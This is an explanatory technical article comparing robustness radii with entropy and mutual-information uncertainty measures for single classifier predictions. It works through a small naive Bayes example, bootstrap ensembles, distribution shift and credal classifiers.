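# Robustness radii and entropy-based uncertainty for individual classifier predictions

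## Judging one prediction at a time

A classifier is a rule that uses the recorded features of a case, such as a patient's test results, to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ill" or "healthy". A program usually learns the rule from past cases, and many classifiers also give a probability for each class. Even when two predictions have the same probability, a slight change to what the classifier has learned may reverse one of them, while a large change leaves the other the same.

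Researchers have two kinds of number for judging a single prediction. An uncertainty measure estimates how much doubt there is about an input's class. Entropy, a common example, is highest when all classes look equally likely. A robustness radius is the size of the smallest change to the learned probabilities that changes the predicted class. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, treat both as ways of assessing reliability but hold that they differ in kind, because an uncertainty measure estimates how much uncertainty there is, whereas a radius gives how much there could be before the prediction changed. If they are right, a careful user wants both numbers, although one would be redundant if the two rose and fell together.

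The radius grew out of imprecise probability, a branch of probability theory that works with sets of distributions instead of a single one. Direct comparisons of the radius with uncertainty measures date from 2025 and 2026 and come mostly from one group at Ghent University, which has worked mainly with small tabular datasets. The 14 datasets in Detavernier and De Bock's 2026 comparison contain between 148 and 3,000 cases each.

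A classifier's overall accuracy is of limited help in judging a single prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) remark in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is for her. She can't learn this from the test's average reliability. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) make the same point in *Robustness quantification* about a classifier that is right 99% of the time, since its user still has to find out whether the current prediction is among the other 1%. With a reliability number for each prediction, a hospital could automate the safest cases and send the doubtful ones to a specialist.

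In machine learning, "robustness" often describes a whole classifier, for instance one whose accuracy holds up on new data. Work on adversarial robustness studies what happens when someone tampers with the input, say by altering a few pixels. Here, robustness is a property of a single prediction and concerns changes to the model while the input stays fixed. One classifier can therefore make a very robust prediction for one patient and a fragile one for the next. Lassance and De Bock (2026) make the same distinction between these uses in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*.

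### From features to a predicted class

The joint probability p(c,f) is the probability that an input has class c and features f. Adding up the joint probabilities over all classes gives p(f), the probability that an input has features f. The conditional probability p(c|f) is the probability of class c given features f, and it equals p(c,f)/p(f). The usual classifier predicts the class with the highest conditional probability. Because p(f) is the same for every class, this is also the class with the highest joint probability.

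So dividing by p(f) does not change the prediction, but it removes information about how common the input is. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Position* that only the joint distribution, the product of p(f) and p(c|f), represents uncertainty completely, because the conditional probabilities alone do not distinguish an ambiguous input of a familiar kind from an input unlike anything in the training data.

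Classifiers differ in which of these probabilities they learn. A generative classifier learns the joint distribution and derives the conditional one from it. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, learns p(c|f) directly and does not model p(f). Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, cite Ng and Jordan's result that discriminative classifiers tend to reach a lower error given enough data, but generative ones approach their own limit with less data and so can be more accurate on small samples. The difference also matters for robustness radii, because a radius that depends on joint probabilities cannot be computed for a classifier that never estimates them.

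Naive Bayes is the simplest generative classifier in common use, and most of the comparisons discussed here rely on it. It assumes that, within each class, the features are independent of one another. The joint probability then breaks into a product:

p(c,f) = p(c) × p(f₁|c) × p(f₂|c) × … × p(f_N|c)

Here p(c) is the share of all cases that belong to class c, often called the prior, and p(fᵢ|c) is the probability of the i-th feature value within that class. The program can estimate each factor by counting. In Detavernier and De Bock's experiments, it also adds a small constant to every count so that a value absent from the training data does not get probability zero. Although the independence assumption is usually false, naive Bayes is often competitive with more complicated classifiers and is a common baseline.

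### An example with three inputs

A model small enough to check by hand shows the difference between joint and conditional probability. It has two classes, each with prior 0.5, and two features. Feature 1 takes the values a, b and c, and feature 2 takes the values u, v and w.

| | a | b | c | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Class 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

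The input X = (a,u) has joint probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 with class 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 with class 2. These sum to 0.34, so the conditional probability of class 1 is 0.32/0.34, or about 0.941. The same steps for Y = (b,v) and Z = (b,u) give the remaining rows.

| Input | Joint with class 1 | Joint with class 2 | p(f) | Class 1 given f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = (a,u) | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.941 |
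| Y = (b,v) | 0.012 | 0.00075 | 0.01275 | 0.941 |
| Z = (b,u) | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.065 | 0.985 |

The classifier predicts class 1 for all three inputs. X and Y both have odds of 16 to 1 for class 1, so their conditional probabilities are equal. In X, each feature value is four times as likely under class 1 as under class 2. In Y, the value b is sixteen times as likely under class 1, while v is equally likely under both classes and only makes the input rarer. X occurs about 27 times as often as Y.

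Suppose the model describes a population of 100,000 cases. Y has 1,200 cases of class 1 and 75 of class 2. Relabelling 563 of the 1,200, about 0.6% of the population, puts class 2 in the majority and reverses the prediction. X has 32,000 cases of one class and 2,000 of the other, so reversing its prediction requires relabelling more than 15,000 cases. Z requires more than 3,150. By this count, the prediction at Z is much easier to reverse than the one at X, although the classifier gives Z the higher probability.

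X and Y are equally robust to a different kind of change, in which class 1 becomes rarer while the features keep the same probabilities within each class. Both flip when class 1 falls below 1 case in 17, while Z flips only when class 1 falls below 1 in 65. A robustness radius therefore measures how robust a prediction is only to the kind of change chosen to define it.

### Where the doubt comes from

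Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the true distribution were known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin toss, for which even the best possible model gives only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Their example is a person who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may be as unsure as someone waiting for the coin to land, but could resolve the doubt with a dictionary.

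Suppose the learned distribution in the example is the true one. Then 5.9% of the cases with features X belong to class 2, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. The same holds for Y. These errors come from aleatoric uncertainty, which better probability estimates cannot remove, though a third feature might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of features.

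The learned distribution is rarely the true one, and Detavernier and De Bock define epistemic uncertainty as the possible gap between the two. They name three causes: the model's assumptions may be wrong, as with the independence assumption of naive Bayes; the training set may be small or unrepresentative; and the data may have changed since training. The example illustrates the second cause. If the training set held 500 cases of class 2, the estimate of 0.01 for the value b would rest on about five of them. Another sample of the same size might well contain ten, which would raise the estimate to 0.02 and lower the probability of class 1 at Y from 0.941 to 0.889. The probability at X would stay the same because X does not involve the value b.

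Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. In his construction, all training cases come from one region, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes every label. The training data carry no information about the bit, so a prediction in the second region stays at fifty-fifty. A single labelled case from that region would settle it. The standard measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, even though no amount of data from the first region reduces it.

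### When the data change

Young's construction is an extreme form of distribution shift, a common problem in which the data a classifier is used on come from a different distribution than its training data. Aldomà and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier work that counts any difference between the two joint distributions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, distinguishes covariate shift, in which p(f) changes but p(c|f) stays the same, from semantic shift, in which the relation between input and class changes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the textbook example of covariate shift, a classifier that learned to recognize dogs from photographs and then has to recognize them in drawings. The drawings still belong to the class "dog", but the classifier fails because it learned nothing about the region where its inputs now fall. In the small model, a shift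 that made the value b common would have a milder effect of this sort, since the classifier would then rely on the estimate based on the least data.

Medical data differ a lot between hospitals. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compares three collections of intensive-care records in pairs. Depending on the pair, between 18 and 29 of 48 patient variables differed significantly in all of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Such differences can greatly reduce accuracy. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classification, a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou scored 97.9% on its own cohort and 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. A skin cancer model's accuracy fell from 81.7% in Vienna to 65.2% in Barcelona, where it detected only 18.6% of melanomas.

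Distribution shift is the main argument for measuring robustness. The training data do not show how far later data will depart from them, so an uncertainty measure computed from the training data cannot take the size of that departure into account. Detavernier and De Bock argue that a robustness radius does not need this information, because it is calculated from the learned distribution alone. That is true, but the prediction is only guaranteed to hold if the actual departure is smaller than the radius, and the user does not know whether it is. A prediction holds if the true distribution would lead to the same prediction, which can still be wrong in the 5.9% of cases that aleatoric uncertainty accounts for at X.

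### Two ways to agree

Uncertainty measures and robustness radii can agree in two ways about which predictions are fragile. They can rank predictions in the same order, from least to most reliable. Only the order is worth comparing, since their values are on different scales. They can also be equally good at identifying wrong predictions. Researchers test this by discarding predictions one by one, starting with the least reliable, and recording the accuracy of the rest, which gives an accuracy-rejection curve.

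Two measures that rank predictions identically always produce identical curves, but different rankings can produce identical curves too. Suppose that only A is wrong among four predictions, and that one measure ranks them A, B, C, D from least to most reliable while another ranks them A, D, C, B. Both measures discard the error first, so their curves are identical, even though they rank the other three predictions in opposite orders. Whether two measures give the same ranking can therefore be proved from their formulas, but whether different rankings give the same curve depends on which predictions are wrong, so checking it requires labelled data.

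The two measures rank X, Y and Z differently. Conditional probability ranks Z first, with X and Y tied behind it. The number of cases one must relabel ranks X first, Z second and Y last. The example has no true labels, so it cannot show which ranking would expose more errors.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, trained a naive Bayes classifier on a breast cancer dataset and plotted entropy against a radius for every test case. The points were scattered rather than lying on a single curve, so the two measures rank the cases differently. Yet the average accuracy along the rejection curve was almost the same, at 0.9968 for entropy and 0.9961 for the radius. This similarity is weak evidence that the two are equally good in general, because the classifier makes so few mistakes on this dataset that any sensible measure would score close to 1.

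## Entropy and mutual information as measures of doubt

The simplest uncertainty measures use only the conditional probabilities that a classifier gives for one input. If ĉ is the predicted class, one minus the maximum probability is

u_max(f) = 1 − p(ĉ|f)

This is the chance that the prediction is wrong, provided the classifier's probabilities are right. The margin compares the predicted class with its closest rival:

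margin(f) = p(ĉ|f) − the highest p(c|f) among the other classes

A large margin suggests a reliable prediction, so a user who wants a number that rises with doubt has to reverse its sign. Shannon entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes:

H(f) = −Σ p(c|f) log₂ p(c|f), summed over the classes c

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. For two classes, it is 0 when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. The three inputs from the small model have the following entropies.

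| Input | One minus maximum | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.323 |
| Y | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.323 |
| Z | 0.015 | 0.969 | 0.115 |

None of these measures distinguishes X from Y, because all of them are computed from p(c|f), and X and Y differ only in p(f). With two classes, the measures also always give the same ranking, since each depends only on the larger probability.

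With three classes, the maximum probability, the margin and entropy can disagree about which prediction is more doubtful. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but the first is more doubtful by the margin (0 against 0.25) and less doubtful by entropy (1 bit against 1.5). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) resolves such conflicts by defining uncertainty in terms of the user's decision, as the loss the user should expect, according to the model's own probabilities, after making the best available choice. If the user must name a class and all errors are equally bad, that loss is one minus the maximum probability. If the user reports probabilities and is scored by the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, it is entropy.

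### An ensemble from one training set

Calculating entropy from a single classifier treats the learned probabilities as correct. To find out how much those probabilities depend on the particular training cases, researchers train several classifiers and compare them. Detavernier and De Bock do this with the bootstrap. They draw n cases at random, with replacement, from a training set of n cases, so the sample contains some cases more than once and leaves out about 37% of the training set. They train a classifier on this sample and repeat the procedure to build an ensemble of M classifiers, with M = 10.

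Each member i gives its own probabilities p_i(c|f) for the input, and the program averages them into p_av(c|f). It then computes three numbers:

total uncertainty = entropy of p_av(c|f)

aleatoric uncertainty = average of the members' own entropies

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

If one ensemble member were known to be right, the remaining doubt about the class would be that member's entropy. Since nobody knows which member is right, the aleatoric term averages the entropies of all members. Subtracting this term from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the mutual information between the class and the identity of the right member. This is the average number of bits that learning which member is right would reveal about the class. It is never negative, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

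Detavernier and De Bock's 2025 paper *Robustness quantification* gives epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric minus total uncertainty, while their 2026 comparison gives it as total minus aleatoric. The 2025 order is probably a slip, because the same paper describes total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Anyone who programs the 2025 formula as printed and rejects the highest scores first will discard the predictions on which the ensemble members agree most.

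The ensemble can separate X from Y. With 500 training cases of each class, only about five in class 2 have the value b, and a bootstrap sample will usually contain between two and eight of them. A member whose sample contains two gives Y a probability of 0.976 for class 1, which falls to 0.909 if the sample contains eight. None of the estimates used for X is as uncertain. Under the usual approximation for sampling error, the mutual information of a large ensemble is about 0.009 bits for Y, 0.002 for Z and 0.0008 for X. X is therefore the most reliable, followed by Z and then Y, the same order as counting relabelled cases gave.

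However, mutual information depends on the amount of training data. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, all three values would fall to about a tenth, while the entropies and the share of cases one must relabel would not change.

### Spread in the probabilities and agreement on the class

Mutual information measures how much the ensemble members' probabilities differ, not how firmly they agree on a class, as two-member ensembles show.

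| Class 1 probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.75 | 0.557 | 0.446 | 0.111 | Yes |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.042 | No |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.000 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | No |

The members at 0.99 and 0.75 both predict class 1, yet this pair has the highest mutual information in the table. The pair at 0.51 and 0.49 has almost none, although its members predict different classes. A user who discarded predictions with high mutual information would drop the first pair's prediction, which is settled, before the second's, which a different training sample could reverse. Total uncertainty more sensibly ranks the second prediction as less certain, because it also includes the uncertainty within each member.

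Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from whatever loss the user cares about. Log loss gives entropy and mutual information. Zero-one loss, which counts errors, gives an epistemic measure equal to the expected gain in accuracy from learning which member is right. This measure is 0 for the pair 0.99 and 0.75, because both members predict the same class. It is 0.12 for 0.62 and 0.38, and 0.01 for 0.51 and 0.49.

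This is closer to what a robustness radius measures, but it counts only reversals that have already happened within the ensemble. A pair of members at 0.99 and 0.75 scores 0, and so does a pair at 0.99 and 0.51, although a small change would reverse the member at 0.51.

### Is mutual information a measure of ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have and show that the entropy-based measures lack several of them. Their main example is a learner that has seen no data and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible as the probability of class 1. All its uncertainty ought to be epistemic, but the formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a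 learner that knows much more, because it is sure the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 and only doesn't know which. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also object that the score changes when the members' predictions shift but stay equally far apart. In the table above, the members at 0.99 and 0.75 are 0.24 apart, as are those at 0.62 and 0.38, but the pair closer to 1 scores more than twice as high.

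Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, for a Bayesian model, mutual information is exactly the expected regret under log loss: the extra loss from predicting with the averaged probabilities instead of the true ones. This explains both odd results. Log loss penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, so a gap of 0.24 adds more loss there. The learner without data, which predicts 0.5, has an expected loss only 0.28 bits higher than that of someone who knows the true probability. Much of the objection is therefore to the name "epistemic uncertainty" and not to the quantity. But a user who cares about the predicted class has little reason to measure regret in log loss.

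Others replace entropy with variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites these objections and uses the variance of the members' probabilities as the epistemic part. Variance removes the dependence on location, so both pairs that are 0.24 apart score 0.0144. But it does not resolve the objection about ignorance, because the learner without data has a variance of 1/12, while the one split between 0 and 1 has 1/4. The settled pair, 0.99 and 0.75, still scores far above 0.51 and 0.49.

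Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum when learning starts. If the two share a scale, this leaves nothing for the aleatoric part, even when the outcome is random. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Detavernier and De Bock likewise call the additive assumption questionable, because an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty already depends on epistemic uncertainty.

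These measures remain in use despite the objections. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls the entropy split standard for several tasks, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still teaches that predictive uncertainty is the sum of a model part and a data part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks but still uses it because of its conceptual foundation and practical success.

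That success depends on the task. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether epistemic scores were higher for images from other collections. With an ensemble, mutual information scored an image from the related CIFAR-100 above one from CIFAR-10 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the zero-one measure. In active learning, where a program chooses which cases a person should label next, the zero-one measure did better on every dataset they report. A later paper on the same approach, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), also argues that the measure should match the loss the user applies to the result.

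Hofman and colleagues prove that the best way to discard unreliable predictions is in order of expected loss, which corresponds to total uncertainty. They therefore question judging aleatoric or epistemic measures by accuracy-rejection curves, as many papers do. Mutual information may do badly on such a curve and still be a good estimate of regret. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets for which several people had labelled each image. They used the spread of human labels as the true distribution, so they could compute regret directly. They also found that performance depended on the task, with some of the methods that came top by one criterion coming bottom by another.

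### Can the two parts be separated?

Even if the formulas are accepted, the estimates may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that produce both estimates, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99, so the images ranked in much the same order on both. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rare in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the decomposition.

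de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If the true quantities go together in a dataset, accurate estimates must go together too. Paplhám and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that err mostly on ambiguous inputs. De Jong and colleagues instead change one source of uncertainty at a time. They train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic part, and they shuffle a growing share of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric part.

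The entropy-based estimates passed some of these tests. The epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew and stayed fairly steady as the labels became noisier. The aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed constant. For an ensemble trained on ImageNet, only the epistemic estimate met both requirements.

In a similar earlier experiment, Wimmer and colleagues saw the aleatoric estimate fall with more data in three of four cases. De Jong and colleagues may have seen the opposite because they trained longer on the smaller sets to avoid underfitting. In both experiments, the estimate changed although the noise in the data had not. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are often coupled in image segmentation too, and that the measure that works best for a task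 may not be the one theory recommends.

The coupling between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is partly arithmetic. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two values. Suppose nine of ten members are certain of class 1. If the tenth is also certain of class 1, both uncertainties are 0. If it is certain of class 2, epistemic uncertainty is 0.469 bits and aleatoric uncertainty is still 0. An epistemic value between 0 and 0.469 bits requires at least one member to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

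With N members, this restriction applies where the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, or 0.1 bits for an ensemble of ten. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact shape of the forbidden region for two classes and conjectured it for more. Close to certainty, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part, whatever their true values. This helps explain why the epistemic share shrinks in larger and more confident networks. In the Christensen experiments, it fell to about 20% of the total for the largest networks. The Ghent comparisons also use ten members, so the same limit applies to their most confident predictions, and a low epistemic score for those predictions partly reflects the ensemble's size.

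### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that such disagreement leaves out bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training sets. In their regression example, an ensemble of networks misses the true curve in a region with hardly any noise. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is high there and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low, although the error comes from the model.

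The independence assumption can bias naive Bayes. Suppose that in the small model the value u always accompanies a, and so adds no evidence. The true odds for class 1 at X are then 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, the probability is 0.8 instead of 0.941, and the entropy is 0.722 bits instead of 0.323. Every bootstrap member counts the same evidence twice, so their predictions agree and the mutual information stays low. More training data would bring the predictions even closer together.

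Something similar happens with a feature value that never occurs in the training set. It cannot occur in any bootstrap sample either, so every member uses only the small constant added to each count. The members may all give nearly the same probability for that value, even though none of them has any data on it.

Young proves a stronger result for some networks trained to predict from a dataset supplied as input. As training succeeds, all ensemble members approach the same best prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero even when the true epistemic uncertainty is positive and constant. In his two-region example, members that have correctly learned to answer fifty-fifty agree completely, though one bit of epistemic uncertainty remains. For networks that fit one fixed dataset exactly, he finds that disagreement reflects the random starting values, on a scale that the person training them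 chooses. Neither result covers a bootstrap ensemble of naive Bayes classifiers, but both show that agreement can come from the training procedure rather than from knowledge.

### Why an unseen shift leaves the score unchanged

Distribution shift is the extreme case of an error that all ensemble members share. For example, two hospitals might use the same classifier and ensemble. At hospital A, patients follow the distribution that produced the training data. At hospital B, a new laboratory method has raised the probability of the value b in class 2 from 0.01 to 0.2. A patient with features Y belongs to class 1 with probability 0.941 at hospital A but only 0.444 at hospital B, so a prediction of class 1 is more likely wrong than right at hospital B.

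The entropy is 0.323 bits at both hospitals, and the mutual information is also the same. Any other score computed from the training data and the patient's features would be the same at both hospitals too, because its inputs are the same. Unlabelled records from hospital B would show that b now occurs in 18% of patients instead of 8.5%, but not which class has changed. As Detavernier and De Bock point out, measuring how far the new distribution differs from the training distribution would require labelled data from the new one, even for a classifier that had learned the training distribution perfectly. This affects the aleatoric estimate too, because the doubt that matters at hospital B depends on probabilities that the classifier was not trained on.

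These scores can still react to a strange input. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell upright rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose, as it should. With an ensemble of networks, both the aleatoric and epistemic parts rose, but with an approximation built around a single network, almost all of the increase was epistemic. This reaction depends on the input being unlike the training data, whereas the patient at hospital B has an ordinary combination of features whose relation to the class has changed.

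A modeller can also build the possibility of a shift into the model, as Young does with the hidden bit in his example. The one bit of mutual information in the unseen region comes entirely from that assumption, and a different assumption would give a different score from the same data.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) split the expected loss of a model's predictions under the true distribution into three terms: the average entropy of the members, the disagreement between them, and the discrepancy between the averaged model and the true distribution. The first two terms require only the model's predictions, but the discrepancy also requires the true distribution, and it is the term that changes between hospital A and hospital B.

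A robustness radius does not contain that term either, and it too is the same at both hospitals.

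## The radius when the whole distribution may be contaminated

The robustness radius comes from work on credal sets, the sets of distributions that imprecise probability uses in place of a single one.

### From several classes to one number

When data are scarce, the class that naive Bayes predicts can depend on the modeller's prior assumptions, such as the size of the constant added to each count. *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (Zaffalon, 1999) extended naive Bayes to credal sets, so that a modeller could use many prior assumptions at once. *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) showed how to learn such a classifier from small or incomplete datasets. A journal article, *The naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2002), followed.

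A credal classifier returns every class that at least one distribution in the set favours, so it returns a single class only when they all favour the same one. Zaffalon's own rule drops a class only if some other class is more probable under every distribution. Suppose the set contains the probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and all mixtures of the two. None of these distributions favours the third class, but no single class beats it under all of them, so Zaffalon's rule keeps it. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) point out in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* that the choice of rule does not affect a radius, because both rules return a single class in exactly the same cases.

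Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, tested a credal classifier on 18 datasets after deleting 5% of the feature values at random. The credal classifier returned one class for 91% of the inputs, and ordinary naive Bayes was right on 83% of these. On the remaining 9%, where the credal classifier returned several classes, naive Bayes was right only 48% of the time. In every dataset, naive Bayes was less accurate on the inputs given several classes than on those given one.

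Corani and Zaffalon found that a low naive Bayes probability often did not identify the inputs for which the credal classifier returned several classes. The credal classifier returned several classes for only 1.5% of the predictions to which naive Bayes gave a probability above 90%, but naive Bayes was right on 54% of that 1.5% and on 94% of the rest. In a dataset with 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier also returned a single class for about 40% of the inputs to which naive Bayes gave a probability of only 50% to 55%.

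With two classes, a credal set gives an interval for the probability of each class, and the classifier returns both classes when the interval contains 0.5. If all intervals were equally wide, a threshold on the naive Bayes probability would give the same result. But the interval widens when the training set has little information about an input, so it can reach 0.5 even if naive Bayes gives a high probability.

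The result depends on the size of the credal set, and nobody knows the right size. The part of Zaffalon's set that represents ignorance before seeing data shrinks as the training set grows. This suits a small sample, but a large training set does not protect against distribution shift. Detavernier and De Bock avoid choosing a size by starting with the learned distribution alone and letting the set grow until a second class appears; the radius is the size of the set at that point. They took the idea from earlier work, including a 2014 paper on graphical models by De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, which drew inspiration from the finding about credal classifiers.

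### Perturbations and the radius

Let p be the learned joint distribution and ĉ the class it predicts for an input with features f. A perturbation of p is a closed set of distributions that contains p. The prediction is robust to this set if ĉ is strictly more probable than every other class given f under every distribution in the set.

To measure robustness, one needs a family of perturbations P_δ, where δ ≥ 0 is the size. The family must meet two conditions:

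- P₀ contains only p.
- If δ₁ ≤ δ₂, then P_δ₂ contains every distribution in P_δ₁.

The radius is the smallest size at which the prediction fails:

r(f) = the smallest δ for which ĉ is not robust to P_δ

The radius is infinite if the prediction stays robust at every contamination size, and zero if two classes already tie under the learned distribution.

This definition allows any family of sets that grows in the required way, and each family gives its own radius. The global radius uses contamination, a technique from robust statistics. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, explain its original purpose, which was to find methods that still give reasonable results when a statistical model is only approximately true. The contaminated set of size ε consists of all distributions of the form

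(1 − ε)p + εq

where q is any distribution over classes and features. In terms of cases, a share 1 − ε still follows the learned distribution, while the remaining share ε comes from a source about which the user assumes nothing.

### Deriving the formula

Take any rival class c. Under a contaminated distribution p′, the predicted class leads this rival by

p′(ĉ,f) − p′(c,f) = (1 − ε)[p(ĉ,f) − p(c,f)] + ε[q(ĉ,f) − q(c,f)]

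The prediction is robust if this lead is positive for every rival and every possible contaminating distribution q. Only the last bracket depends on q. Its minimum is −1, reached when q gives probability 1 to class c together with features f. The worst contaminating source therefore produces only cases with the input's exact features and the rival's class.

The easiest rival to promote is the class with the second-highest joint probability. If Δ is the gap between the two highest joint probabilities at f, the smallest possible lead is (1 − ε)Δ − ε. This is positive as long as ε is less than Δ/(1 + Δ), so

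r_glob(f) = Δ/(1 + Δ)

Detavernier and De Bock first proved this in 2025 using the ratio of the two joint probabilities. In 2026 they restated robustness in terms of the difference, which shortens the proof.

Because Δ cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only if the learned distribution gives probability 1 to class ĉ with features f. Even then, a source that supplies half of all cases can produce a tie.

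The small model's population of 100,000 shows where the formula comes from. Among cases with features X, 32,000 are class 1 and 2,000 are class 2. Adding 30,000 class 2 cases with these features produces a tie, and the added cases then make up 30,000 of 130,000, or 23.1%. A tie takes 1,125 added cases for Y, or 1.1% of the enlarged population, and 6,300 for Z, or 5.9%.

| Input | Δ | r_glob | Entropy (bits) |
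|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30000 | 0.231 | 0.323 |
| Y | 0.01125 | 0.011 | 0.323 |
| Z | 0.06300 | 0.059 | 0.115 |

X and Y have the same entropy, but the radius of X is about twenty times that of Y. Z has lower entropy than X, but its radius is only about a quarter as large. The table also shows why the size of a fixed credal set matters. A credal classifier would return both classes only for Y with 5% contamination, and for both Y and Z with 10%.

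Counting relabelled cases gave the same order of X, Z and Y. Relabelling a case from the predicted class as the rival narrows the gap between them by two cases, so a tie requires relabelling a share Δ/2 of the population. Statisticians call this measure of change the total variation distance. Δ/2 and Δ/(1 + Δ) both rise with Δ, so the two radii always rank predictions the same way.

### What the radius guarantees

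Lassance and De Bock state that, for radii based on a distance between distributions, a prediction holds if the actual distribution departs from the learned one by less than the prediction's radius. Similarly, under contamination, the prediction holds if the actual distribution is a mixture of the learned one and another distribution whose share is smaller than the radius.

In hospital B, the probability of the value b in class 2 rose from 0.01 to 0.2. If a and c became rarer in proportion, each combination of class 2 with a or c is 19.2% less common than before. Contamination with a share ε can reduce the probability of a combination by at most that share, so the smallest contamination that could turn the learned distribution into hospital B's is 19.2%. X has a larger radius, so its prediction must hold. The guarantee does not cover Y and Z, whose radii are smaller. The prediction at Y reverses,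 with 1,500 cases of class 2 against 1,200 of class 1, while the one at Z holds, with 6,400 of class 1 against 2,000 of class 2.

The gap Δ also gives a sharper guarantee. A prediction can change only if the errors in the joint probabilities of the predicted class and a rival add up to at least Δ. At Z, the joint probability of class 2 rises by 0.019, less than the gap of 0.063, so the prediction is safe. At Y, it rises by 0.01425, more than the gap of 0.01125, so the guarantee does not apply.

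The staff at hospital B could make neither calculation without labelled records. But the global radius does rank Y as the most fragile of the three, whereas entropy ties Y with X. Mutual information from a large ensemble also put Y last, so this example favours the radius over entropy but not over every uncertainty measure.

### Why common inputs score higher

Since a joint probability is p(f) times a conditional one, the gap between two joint probabilities is

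Δ = p(f) × margin(f)

For X this is 0.34 × 0.882 = 0.30, and for Y it is 0.01275 × 0.882 = 0.01125. The margins are equal, so the two radii differ only because X is about 27 times as common. Detavernier and De Bock describe the global radius as similar in style to the margin, but call its use of joint instead of conditional probabilities a crucial difference.

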